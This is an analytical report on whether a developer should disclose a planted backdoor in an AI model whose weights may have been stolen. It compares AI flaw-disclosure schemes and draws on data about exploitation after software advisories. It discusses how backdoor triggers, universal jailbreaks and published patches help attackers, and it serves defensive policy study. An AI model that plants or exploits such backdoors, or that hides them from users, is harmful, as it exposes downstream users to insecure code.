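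A notice can also help a thief sell the model. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that the file on offer is genuine, and a genuine copy with no backdoor would be worth 100. The buyer will pay at most 30. Then the developer publishes the trigger for a backdoor in the model, and the seller uses it to show that the file has that backdoor. The backdoor lowers the model's value to 60, but the buyer is now nearly sure the file is genuine and will pay almost 60. The notice lowers the price only if buyers were already more than 60% sure. This matters most for a model that the developer never released, because if the public once had access to the model, a buyer can already compare the file's answers with old ones.

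A notice about a dangerous capability may save a thief from having to search for it. For example, a group that uses a stolen model to write phishing emails might not know that the model can also find unknown flaws in industrial software.

Finally, the developer can end its silence at any time but can't take back a notice. If it is unsure who holds the weights, it can wait for the investigation to finish and still decide whether to publish one.

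### What silence costs other people

While the developer waits, the unwitting firm's customers may be running insecure code, as may hospitals or banks that bought software from them. If the developer leaves the backdoor in place to hamper a hostile state, it also accepts these risks on their behalf.

Secrets kept for use against adversaries can also leak. In 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers released a collection of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). Attackers then used tools the government had lost to carry out wide-scale attacks on victims in the US and abroad, according to The Washington Times (2017). A leaked trigger would be much easier to use than those tools, and holders would have had no warning.

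Legitimate users need the notice too, including those the developer can't contact privately, such as people who copied the old model's code into an open project.

Someone else may also find the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model allegedly discovered thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in testing. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) features an analysis that describes AI tools for finding vulnerabilities as emerging in both the US and China. These tools make it riskier to keep a software flaw secret. They are weaker evidence that someone would find a backdoor's trigger, because searching a program's code is a different task from searching a model's weights for one odd phrase. But if the hostile state that holds the copy also planted the backdoor,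 it already knows the trigger, so secrecy gives the developer's government no advantage over it.

A developer's silence is therefore easiest to defend when the flaw is a dangerous capability and hardest when it is a planted backdoor in a model that other people still use.

### How the US government decides

The US government faces a similar choice when one of its agencies finds a software flaw it could use for spying. Healey and Daniel recall in *After the Flood* (2026) that some of these flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the vendors. The government makes the decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" are the competing interests of different agencies. The charter, published as the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest"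 in using the flaw.

The process has five main steps.

1. An agency learns of a vulnerability that is newly discovered and not publicly known. It sends the details to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends either disclosing or restricting them.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. Those that object then try to reach a consensus with the agency that submitted it.
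4. If they can't agree, a review board decides. Its members come from civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury as well as from defence and intelligence agencies. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to inform the vendor within seven business days. If it is to restrict, the board looks at the flaw again every year.

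The public record shows little of how well this works. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten of them were reconsidered cases from earlier years, so the later reviews do lead to disclosures. The appendix doesn't give the number retained, so readers can't work out how often the government chooses disclosure. ODNI also doesn't know how many of the 39 vulnerabilities vendors had patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that loopholes let the government exclude some flaws from review. Healey and Daniel argue that the process has to change because AI will produce a large number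 of new vulnerabilities.

The process doesn't bind private companies, but a developer could ask the same questions. Suppose a few licensed customers still run the old model with the backdoor, and the developer can't tell whether a stolen copy exists. The table paraphrases the charter's criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Answer for the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | How widely do people use the product, and would attackers exploit the flaw? | Few people still run the model, but code it wrote may be in many products. Attackers would find the trigger easy to use. |
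| Vulnerability | What access does an attacker need, and how likely is discovery? | An attacker only needs to get the phrase into a request. Strangers probably won't guess it, but whoever planted it knows it. |
| Impact | How bad is the harm, and will enough users fix the flaw to outweigh what attackers learn? | The harm could be serious. Licensed customers can switch models, but an unknown holder may do nothing. |
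| Mitigation | Can users protect themselves, and would a fix reach them? | They can scan the code without knowing the trigger. No fix from the developer will reach a stolen copy. |
| Operational value | Does the flaw help against important targets, and is there another way to get the same result? | Only if a hostile holder exists and officials can get text to its copy. |
| Commercial relations | What happens if companies learn that the government knew? | For a developer, customers would learn that it had let them ship insecure code. |
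| International relations | What happens if other governments learn that it knew? | Allied governments might use products containing the code. |

Most of the answers favour a warning. The only strong argument for secrecy is operational value, which depends on a copy that may not exist. But the answers on impact and mitigation count against publishing the trigger, since strangers could use it at once and an unknown holder can take some precautions without it. The charter allows options between full disclosure and silence, such as giving protective advice without revealing the flaw. The developer could give licensed customers the trigger in confidence and publish a notice that describes the symptoms and tells everyone to scan code from the old model. It could review the decision every year, or as soon as an outsider reports the trigger.

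The operational argument would be much stronger, and could prevail, if no customer ran the model, little of its code were still in use and investigators had good evidence that a hostile state held the only copy. But a developer should be wary of reaching that conclusion alone. In the government's process, agencies that want to use a flaw have to argue with agencies that want it fixed. A company's security, legal and sales staff all answer to the same executives, who may prefer silence partly because it spares them an embarrassing announcement. An outside coordinator with no stake in the company's sales could argue for disclosure.

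## Proposals and policies for disclosing AI flaws since 2024

Researchers and independent evaluators have started to write rules for disclosing AI flaws. Nearly all of these rules are for outsiders who have found a flaw in a model and want the developer to fix it. In the invented case, the developer found the backdoor itself, and its own service is already safe. But the rules are still relevant because they affect how much becomes public about a model and how soon, and an unknown holder of the weights can read whatever is public.

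### The earlier case for telling users

The argument that notices about AI flaws should reach users as well as vendors is older than these rules. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if the CVE catalogue gave identifiers to flaws in machine learning, including both the algorithms that train models and the trained models themselves. Academic researchers already knew many ways to attack such systems, but had no clear way to communicate with the people who ran them and usually published new attacks without warning anyone first.

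A CVE identifier could help because so much security work starts from one. Scanning tools look up each product's version in the CVE catalogue, and American federal agencies required to patch all "known" vulnerabilities usually take this to mean those with identifiers. Spring and colleagues doubted that a simple scan would find flaws in machine learning, since proprietary products rarely reveal which model or algorithm they use. Owners would have to rely on notes in their own inventories for some time. Such notes would not help a firm that doesn't know it holds a stolen model, because its inventory lists the model under the contractor's name for it.

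Spring and colleagues also thought that owners could act on a notice about a flaw even when nobody knows how to fix it, rather than just learning which of their systems were vulnerable. An owner can still decide that the system isn't worth the risk, limit what it has access to, or put other protections around it. None of these steps needs a vendor, so they are as available to someone with copied weights as to a paying customer.

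Severity scores are harder to carry over from ordinary software to AI models. Spring and colleagues tried to score CERT's notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent on the industry's usual ten-point scale, which is based on the "reasonable worst case". A classifier might be steering a car, so the flaw scored 10.0, the maximum. They suspected that the scale was at fault. A developer scoring a flaw in copied weights has the same difficulty, because it doesn't know whether the copy is being used to draft emails or run a factory.

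The catalogue's rules at the time also excluded products that were neither licensable nor publicly available. The old model in the invented case would probably have qualified because customers had licensed it. A model that a thief copied before its release might not have qualified. A notice about it would then have lacked the one part that works equally well for every kind of holder.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

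In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a process that resembles software disclosure but judges each model against its own documentation. They count unexpected behaviour as a flaw if it falls outside the model's intent and scope. Intent is the model's stated purpose, and scope covers what the developer has declared it can and can't do, including its known limitations.

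The usual definition of a vulnerability fits models badly because everyone expects them to make some mistakes. A developer learns almost nothing from a report that a spam filter missed one email, but an easy method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. Someone who reports bias needs enough examples to show that they didn't collect only the worst ones.

Under this definition, what counts as a flaw depends on what the developer has written down. A planted backdoor would almost always count. Dropped rows in a table would count if they exceeded the developer's stated error rate. A weakness in safeguards counts only if the developer claimed to have safeguards, and Cattell and colleagues point out that some models, such as an early one from Mistral, are meant for other people to build systems on. A dangerous capability might not be a flaw, because the developer may have intended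 it, as with a model built to find security holes in software.

The developer records intent and scope in a model card, a standard document that describes a model and its uses. Cattell and colleagues want these cards to include a mission statement, precise measures of performance and a list of unresolved issues. The list would cover fundamental flaws that nobody can correct and problems that may take years to solve. In one sample entry, they warn that an image model is vulnerable to a certain kind of adversarial example and advise against using it for sensitive applications.

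That entry is already a small public advisory. It identifies a model, describes a flaw and gives an instruction that doesn't depend on a patch. A holder can read it without contacting anyone. But the list is also meant to rule out new reports of known issues, so a developer could add an issue mainly to stop complaints about it, and write the entry too vaguely to help a user.

Cattell and colleagues also distinguish the card for a model from the card for a whole system. A language model's card might include a warning that it can produce hate speech, while the system's card describes a second model that blocks it. A thief who took only the first model's weights lacks the second model, so the reassurance on the system's card doesn't apply. The model's card is the useful one for unknown holders, provided the developer keeps it online and up to date after retiring the model.

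When somebody finds a flaw that isn't on the card, the proposed procedure has four steps.

1. Submission. A user sends in one or more inputs, together with outputs that the model should not have produced, and explains how these conflict with the card.
2. Triage. The vendor checks that the examples support the report.
3. Review. The vendor decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the intent. It can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds.
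4. Adjudication. If the vendor rejects the report, the submitter can appeal to a panel of independent experts, who may examine confidential data from the vendor.

Accepted reports would form a catalogue called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE. Examples of each flaw would stay on file so that the vendor could test later versions for it. If the examples were public, they could also help a holder of copied weights, because the copied model would keep failing the test long after the hosted one passed.

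The panel exists because Cattell and colleagues don't think a vendor should make the final decision about its own flaws, especially when only the vendor can verify them. In unusual cases the panel could also decide that an issue outside the card's scope deserves public disclosure because of its potential impact. A developer inclined to keep quiet about a stolen model needs this kind of outside check. But the panel hears a case only after someone has submitted a report. If the developer's own engineer finds the backdoor and the executives decide not to disclose it, nobody outside the company knows there is anything to appeal.

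The proposal sets no general deadline for publication. Cattell and colleagues cite as good practice the researchers who privately told OpenAI about a way to make ChatGPT repeat its training data, then published after 90 days. They planned a trial of the whole procedure for the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, with model cards, vendor responses and an adjudication panel. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) judged that the trial showed structured testing by outsiders to be feasible at scale. Ghosh is a lead author of both papers, so this judgment is not independent. It also concerns only finding and judging flaws, and doesn't address whether users acted on what they learned.

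### Disclosure without a patch to wait for

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue in *Position: Mind the Gap* that attempts to adapt existing software processes to AI security are "doomed to fail". Software disclosure gives a vendor time to write a patch. For many attacks on large models, nobody has a reliable defence, so it isn't clear what the vendor would do with the time. Bieringer and colleagues regard the right way to disclose such flaws as an open question.

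They also criticise reporting schemes that record only the harm an AI system has done. A draft international standard builds on a set of 29 fields from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and none of the fields covers who the attackers are or what they can exploit. Without that information, it is hard to judge whether an early warning would protect more people than it endangered by pointing attackers to open targets. A developer whose model may have been stolen has to make the same judgement with even less information, because it doesn't know who would receive the warning.

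One proposal is the "disclosure dataset". Organisations would collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which would spread the cost of preparing the data and give providers time to tighten access to their models before each release. A holder of copied weights could use a batch to build a filter or retrain the model. But the time before release would not protect the copy, because no provider controls access to it. Hiding a backdoor's trigger among thousands of other inputs would also be unsafe, because an attacker could try them all automatically.

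Companies often refuse to share the model or data that others would need to check a report. Bieringer and colleagues propose finding the underlying cause of an incident and demonstrating it on a different, public model. For example, if a string makes one language model repeat private training data, other developers can test whether it does the same to theirs. A suspicious holder of copied weights could also run the demonstration, without having to trust the developer. The method suits weaknesses that many models share, but it would not work for a backdoor planted in only one model, because the public model would not have it.

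Warning people about a flaw is difficult partly because models are hard to trace. Developers often train an existing model further for a new purpose, as when others turned Meta's Llama models into medical tools. Bieringer and colleagues recommend exact version numbers and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and data that went into a product, so that warnings can reach other products with the same flaw. Licensed customers could keep such a list accurately, but a seller of stolen weights would have a strong incentive to falsify it.

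How serious a flaw is also depends on the model's new purpose. If a vision system confuses red with green, the results are much worse in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout sorting apples. A developer can ask its customers what they use a model for, but it can't ask unknown holders of copied weights, so a public notice would have to describe the behaviour precisely enough for each reader to work out the consequences.

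### Routing reports by model

A single flaw can affect models from several companies, and the person who finds it often has to contact each one separately. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, describe a remedy that they credit to earlier work by Longpre and others. A coordination centre would tag each report and send it to everyone subscribed to those tags. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", while a government agency might ask for all reports about cybersecurity.

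Subscriptions could in principle reach an unknown holder without the developer learning who it is. That depends on who may subscribe, which Majumdar and colleagues don't discuss. If anyone can, a thief could sign up under a false name and receive reports about the stolen model, and so could people who want to attack the developer's service before the fix is ready. Vetting subscribers keeps both groups out. A centre could perhaps send full reports to vetted subscribers immediately and a summary to everyone else later, but the holder would then get only what the rest of the public gets.

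FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, routes flaw reports by model. To design it, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT, and compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. Nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

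The nine and the eight are not the same systems, and an unknown holder would care mostly about the nine.

| Public disclosure and coordination | Systems |
|---|---|
| Both | Anthropic's and Google's vulnerability programmes, OpenAI's bug bounty, CERT, Mozilla's 0DIN, the OECD's framework |
| Public disclosure only | AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), AI Incident Database, AIAAIC |
| Coordination only | CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), MITRE ATLAS |
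| Neither | OpenAI's form for reporting content |

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive, or share them with competitors whose models might have the same weakness. The three public databases look more promising for a holder of copied weights because they cover any company's systems and are meant to be read, but AVID had only 53 entries in June 2025, by Bieringer and colleagues' count. The AI Incident Database had over 1,000, drawn largely from news coverage, so a flaw that hasn't yet caused a newsworthy incident is unlikely to be in it.

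FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question sends the reporter to specialised authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The answers to the other two determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have about 30. FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. It uses the model named in the report to suggest which developers, security teams, coordinators and databases should receive the report, and the reporter decides where to send it.

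FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default and has no way to publish them itself, so an unknown holder would learn of a flaw only if one of the recipients published it. Different recipients can see different amounts of detail, with public information going to incident databases and full technical details to developers. For a backdoor, the public entry could describe insecure code, and a private one could include the trigger phrase.

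The standard file format might help holders more than the routing does. CERT already publishes its notices in a machine-readable format, so someone with a copied model could download every new notice and search the copies for the model's name, without subscribing to anything that would reveal an interest in it.

A flaw report goes to the wrong place when the reporter names the wrong developer. Suppose the unwitting firm notices that its "custom" model sometimes writes insecure code, and reports this through FLARE-AI. The report goes to the contractor that sold the model, who may well ignore it. If the firm also sends a copy to a coordinator who has seen the same odd behaviour in the original, the report might expose the theft. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread from one model to another through further training to future work, so for now someone would have to remember the original's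 behaviour to notice the match.

In 2024, CERT published lessons from its own machine-learning cases. Longpre and colleagues cite these lessons as a sign that the established coordinators have begun to handle AI flaws, though they think AI flaw reporting in general is still decades behind software flaw reporting.

### Transluce's exception for flaws that nobody can patch

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* from Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, comes closest to addressing the problem of copied weights. The policy, whose first version is dated August 27, 2026, sorts flaws into two classes.

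A security vulnerability is a reproducible problem that people widely agree is undesirable, that attackers could use to do concrete harm in the near term, and that has a specific and feasible technical fix. This category includes ordinary hacking flaws and a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer almost any forbidden request. Most other problems with a model's conduct, from flattery to deception, are behavioural flaws.

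Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days before telling the public, unless both agree to an extension and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. For behavioural flaws, it sets no deadline and decides case by case whether to publish and whether to warn the developer beforehand. One factor is whether public knowledge would help consumers choose safer products without giving attackers much help.

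One of several exceptions allows Transluce to withhold information hazards, meaning details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as instructions for making dangerous biological or chemical materials. This applies especially to open-weight models and other "systems where such flaws could not feasibly be patched".

A stolen copy is such a system, and attackers who learn of a flaw in it can exploit the flaw for as long as the copy runs. On a simple reading, then, the exception supports keeping flaws in copied weights secret. That seems right for a dangerous capability, since a hostile holder would gain more from the details than defenders would.

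For other flaws, a public notice can be useful even when the developer cannot patch copies of the model. When a developer repairs a hosted model, its users are safe whether or not they have heard about the flaw, so withholding the details does them little harm. Someone with a copy doesn't get the repair, and a public notice may be their only protection. Disclosure should therefore depend less on whether the developer can patch the copy than on whether the holder can do something useful without a patch, such as checking the model's code for security holes or switching to another model.

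Transluce is concerned about disclosures that would mainly benefit malicious actors rather than defenders, and it may tell a developer more than it tells the public. It can also withhold some of the inputs that trigger a flaw, so that it can later test whether the developer has really fixed it. Under this wording, Transluce could warn everyone about the insecure code and share the trigger phrase only with the developer.

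The harder problem is that an evaluator can't apply the exception to copies it has never heard of. Anyone can see that a model is open-weight. A theft may be known only to the developer, or to nobody but the thief. Suppose Transluce had found the backdoor while the old model was still in service:

- On day 0, Transluce reports it to the developer.
- On day 20, the developer moves its customers to a new model.
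- On day 45, the developer's security team finds that an intruder had access to the old weights.
- On day 60, Transluce is due to publish.

If the developer has kept the intrusion secret, Transluce has little reason to leave out the trigger, because as far as it knows the flaw no longer exists anywhere. If the developer has told Transluce about the intrusion in confidence, the two can agree on a notice that omits the trigger and includes advice for anyone still running the model. The slow revision of Fireworks AI's first bulletin suggests that a discovery this late is quite plausible.

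The 60-day delay also harms a holder of copied weights more than it harms a customer, because the copy will not receive a fix. A holder who would have stopped using the model on day 1 if warned instead produces insecure code for two months.

### Who would hear of the flaw

| Scheme | Who receives the report | What becomes public, and when | Could an unknown holder learn of the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
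| CVE identifiers for machine learning (Spring and colleagues) | The vendor, where there is one | A catalogue entry, normally after the vendor has had time to respond | Yes, if the model qualifies for an entry and the holder knows its real name |
| Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (Cattell and colleagues) | The vendor, then a panel if the submitter appeals | Unresolved issues on the model card, and accepted reports in a catalogue, with no fixed deadline | Yes, under the same condition about the name |
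| Disclosure datasets (Bieringer and colleagues) | Organisations that pool their data | Harmful inputs, in batches | Yes, if the batch is open to everyone |
| Tagged reports (Majumdar and colleagues) | Subscribers to the tag | Unspecified | Only if anyone can subscribe |
| FLARE-AI (Longpre and colleagues) | Whomever the reporter selects | Nothing directly, though a recipient may publish | Only through a recipient that publishes |
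| Evaluator's policy (Transluce) | The developer, and sometimes other developers and hosting platforms | Security vulnerabilities, usually within 60 days, and some behavioural flaws, minus hazardous details | Usually, unless Transluce withholds the details |

These schemes are for developers, coordinators, researchers, legitimate users and the general public. None was designed for an unknown holder of copied weights, who can learn from them only as a member of the public.

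Work that mentions stolen models treats the theft as the incident and the developer as the victim. Bieringer and colleagues discuss how to tell whether a thief copied a model's file or imitated the model by querying it repeatedly. The sample report in Longpre and colleagues' paper describes how researchers extracted one layer of the weights of two OpenAI models through the company's public interface, and it lists developers and organisations as the affected parties. Neither paper discusses what the new holder of the weights ought to know about them.

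The reporting forms also lack a standard field for whether copies of the model exist outside the developer's control. Longpre and colleagues compared the forms on more than two dozen kinds of information, including the severity of a flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the industry it affects, but the existence of such copies was not among them. A developer could mention copies in a free-text field, but a coordinator who sorts reports by their standard fields might miss this and close the case once the hosted model was safe.

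The schemes also depend on an outsider to act first. Transluce's 60-day period begins when it notifies the developer, and the adjudication panel acts only after an appeal. In the invented case, no outsider has found the backdoor, so the developer could follow all of these proposals without publishing anything.

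## What happened after software advisories were published

Software vendors have published advisories for decades, and researchers have measured how vendors and attackers responded. Their results can replace some of the guesses in the worked example, especially the guess about how much a notice raises the chance that somebody exploits a flaw. But these studies were observational. Nobody chose at random which flaws to publish, so published flaws may differ from unpublished ones in ways that also affect how often attackers exploit them.

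### Whether publicity speeds up a patch

People often argue that publishing flaws pushes slow vendors to fix their products. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this on flaws from the early 2000s in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They estimated that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day once the public knew of the flaw. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), used records from CERT and the website SecurityFocus. It estimated a similar increase of 137% and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

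Severity may distort the comparison. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blogger's re-analysis of the group's data, found that publicly known flaws stayed unpatched longer than flaws known only to the vendor. The blogger suggested that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, the blogger concluded that patches took 35% longer on average when disclosure was private.

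That conclusion looks doubtful. The blogger used a Cox model, which estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a positive coefficient means faster patching. The coefficient for open-source vendors is positive, as expected, because they patch faster. The coefficient for private disclosure is also positive on average, so unless the blogger coded that variable in reverse, the result matches the raw data and contradicts Arora and colleagues. The blogger also admits that the model fits poorly. The claim that publicity speeds up patching is therefore less certain than a figure like 29 days makes it seem.

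For a holder of stolen weights, what attackers do after publication matters much more than how quickly a patch appears.

### Whether attackers follow the advisory

*Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) examines how disclosure and patches affect attackers as well as vendors. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) compares attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch and published flaws with one. The data are counts of attacks on honeypots, which are computers that researchers leave exposed to see who attacks them.

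On average, flaws with a patch drew the most attacks, but attacks fell, at least at first, when a vendor patched a flaw that the public already knew about. When the patch was the first public sign of the flaw, attacks spiked and then declined. This suggests that attackers can learn from a patch, which a notice about stolen weights would not include. But vendors may hurry to patch flaws that attackers already favor, which would make patches look more dangerous than they are. Honeypots also mostly catch people who attack whatever they find, whereas whoever exploits a stolen model may have a particular target.

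*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) found that when software flaws already being exploited in secret were disclosed, the volume of attacks increased by up to 100,000 times. Bilge and Dumitraș searched records of the files on 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws, then checked whether any had appeared before the flaw became public. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had known were exploited that early. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average.

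The last figure is a maximum, and it partly reflects how rare the secret attacks were. Security companies also learn what to look for after disclosure, so some of the increase may come from better detection. Still, the result suggests that whoever planted a backdoor in a developer's model could exploit it for most of a year without the victims noticing, and that a notice that includes the trigger could attract many more attackers.

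The amount of detail also seems to matter. Mitra and Ransbotham, in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared flaws that finders disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed through more limited channels. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, although the total volume of attacks was no higher. The effect was larger in periods when people reported many flaws, perhaps because defenders were busy. Part of the difference may arise because finders choose full disclosure for different kinds of flaw, or because full details help defenders write detection rules, which makes early attacks easier to see.

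### A busy year for advisories

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted the catalogue entries that 21 major vendors and open-source projects published for high- and critical-severity flaws. There were about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. The June count was more than three times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Epoch AI's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) originally put the June count at more than 3.5 times that record, but later revisions to the entries raised the old record from roughly 440 to 490.

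The CVE catalogue as a whole gained 17,004 entries in October 2026, up from 4,235 a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). The monthly totals for the year add up to more than 100,000 by November 21. In June, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, had expected about 66,000 for the whole year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

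AI tools don't explain all of this growth. More people are looking for flaws, and Help Net Security notes that some organisations have been adding old records to the catalogue. Vendors also find many of the flaws themselves. Google's staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one July update to its Chrome browser, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026).

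Attackers have exploited only a small share of these flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, compared disclosures with known attacks. It found that attackers exploited 141 flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). That was about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

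VulnCheck, a security company that keeps a broader list of exploited flaws, found an exploitation rate of about 1.3% in the first half of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). The rate was about the same for flaws found with AI. The table combines the two sets of figures.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
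| Flaws that attackers exploited, monthly average (Google) | 10.5 | 18 (January to August) |
| Flaws that attackers exploited as zero-days, monthly average (Google) | 8 | 11 (January to August) |
| Median time from CVE publication to known exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 days | 80 days (January to June) |
| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of CVE publication (VulnCheck) | 29% | 23% (January to June) |

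In Google Threat Intelligence Group's data, the number of flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch was publicly available, known as n-days, rose from between two and three a month to about seven. Google's researchers suspect that AI tools help attackers turn patches and disclosure announcements into attacks. But they warn in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026) that one campaign or a large batch of disclosures can change such small counts a lot. As of July, Business Standard reported no rise in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws.

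These rates give a rough check on the worked example, which assumed that including the trigger in a notice would raise the chance of an attack by 2 percentage points. The notice would reduce total harm only if the increase were below 1.35 points. For an average software flaw, the total chance of exploitation is between about 0.2% and 1.3%, depending on whose count is used, so the 2-point assumption may look too pessimistic.

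A backdoor with a published trigger is more like the flaws Google rates as high-risk than like the average flaw. According to ITPro, high-risk flaws make up about 3% of disclosures, or somewhat under 2,000 from January to August. Attackers exploited 75 of them in that period, or roughly 4%. That figure is partly circular if Google's raters take known attacks into account, and it includes attacks that would have happened without any advisory. VulnCheck's figures suggest that attackers were already using almost a quarter of exploited flaws by the day of publication. It is therefore plausible that a notice that prints the trigger raises the chance of exploitation by 2 or 3 percentage points, and at that level the full notice in the example still does more harm than good.

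### From patch to exploit in half an hour

Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, says he turned a published patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, he compared the source code of React, a popular framework for building websites, before and after several security updates, and a language model helped him with the rest. Experienced engineers used to need days for the same work. This is one researcher's account of his own success and doesn't show how often the method fails.

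But attackers have automated the same method. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that in November, Google's investigators described a system that compared old and new versions of website software around the clock. The system, found on a server left open to the internet, worked out what each fix had repaired, wrote an attack and launched it at sites that hadn't updated. AI suits this work because a patch narrows the search to a few changed lines.

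Other estimates of how quickly attackers exploit flaws differ because they measure different things. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future said that the average time to exploitation had fallen from 72 hours to 24, according to Business Standard, whereas VulnCheck's median is still 80 days. VulnCheck also found that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication had stayed level, at roughly 200 in half a year. Attackers now exploit some flaws within days, but they still take months to exploit many others, if they exploit them at all.

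A developer that fixes a hosted model doesn't publish the new weights, so outsiders can't compare them with the old ones. Someone with a stolen copy could instead send the same requests to the copy and the repaired service and compare the answers. This might reveal a repaired malfunction, but it would reveal a backdoor only if one of the requests contained the trigger. The comparison would help little in the invented case, because the developer replaced the old model with a different one and the answers would differ everywhere.

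An advisory's wording matters more for a model than for ordinary software. Attackers can learn most of what a vague software advisory omits by studying the patch, but if a model advisory omits the trigger for a flaw, most readers will not learn it.

Keeping a flaw secret while preparing a fix has also become harder. The Decoder reports that Anand was the eleventh person in six weeks to report the same flaw in an online shop. In another case, a researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches, but others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours. These cases support a higher rediscovery rate than Rescorla's old data did, at least for code that many people search with similar tools. They don't show that anyone would rediscover a trigger phrase.

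### OpenAI's plan for telling people in stages

In October 2026, OpenAI proposed a disclosure process meant to give defenders more time before a flaw becomes public. The process came out of two months of work on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages, each of which tells more people about the flaw.

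| Stage | Who learns of the flaw | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software's maintainers, researchers and technical partners | They confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use frontier models to look for ways around it. |
| 2 | Affected organisations, such as distributors, hosting providers and security vendors | They adapt the fix to older releases, test temporary protections and write filters that block attacks. |
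| 3 | Governments, which for PHP included the White House, CISA and international partners | They join the response. |
| 4 | More distributors, providers and operators | The maintainers widen the circle once the fix and the disclosure plans are settled. |
| 5 | Everyone | The patch comes out, and the responders publish guidance and help operators install it. |

OpenAI proposes deciding who hears early by considering an organisation's protective role, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can handle sensitive information. The maintainers make the final decision, and each participant gets only the detail it needs. An unknown holder would hear nothing until the fifth stage.

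The second stage could still help unknown holders. Before publishing its notice, the developer in the invented case could tell companies that make code scanners what kind of security hole the old model writes, and those companies wouldn't need to know the trigger. An unwitting firm that already scanned its code would then get some protection, even if it never read the notice or learned which model it had bought. Its customers would too, if they scanned the software they received.

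The PHP case shows how easily the stages can be disrupted. The maintainers planned to release their fixes on October 22 but released them a day early after information came out ahead of schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, set off the early disclosure. He apologised, then argued that publishing was justified because attackers were already using the flaw, according to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*. Others disputed this. OpenAI's plan calls for revisiting the timetable if attackers start using a flaw or details leak, but the people involved still have to agree on whether either has happened.

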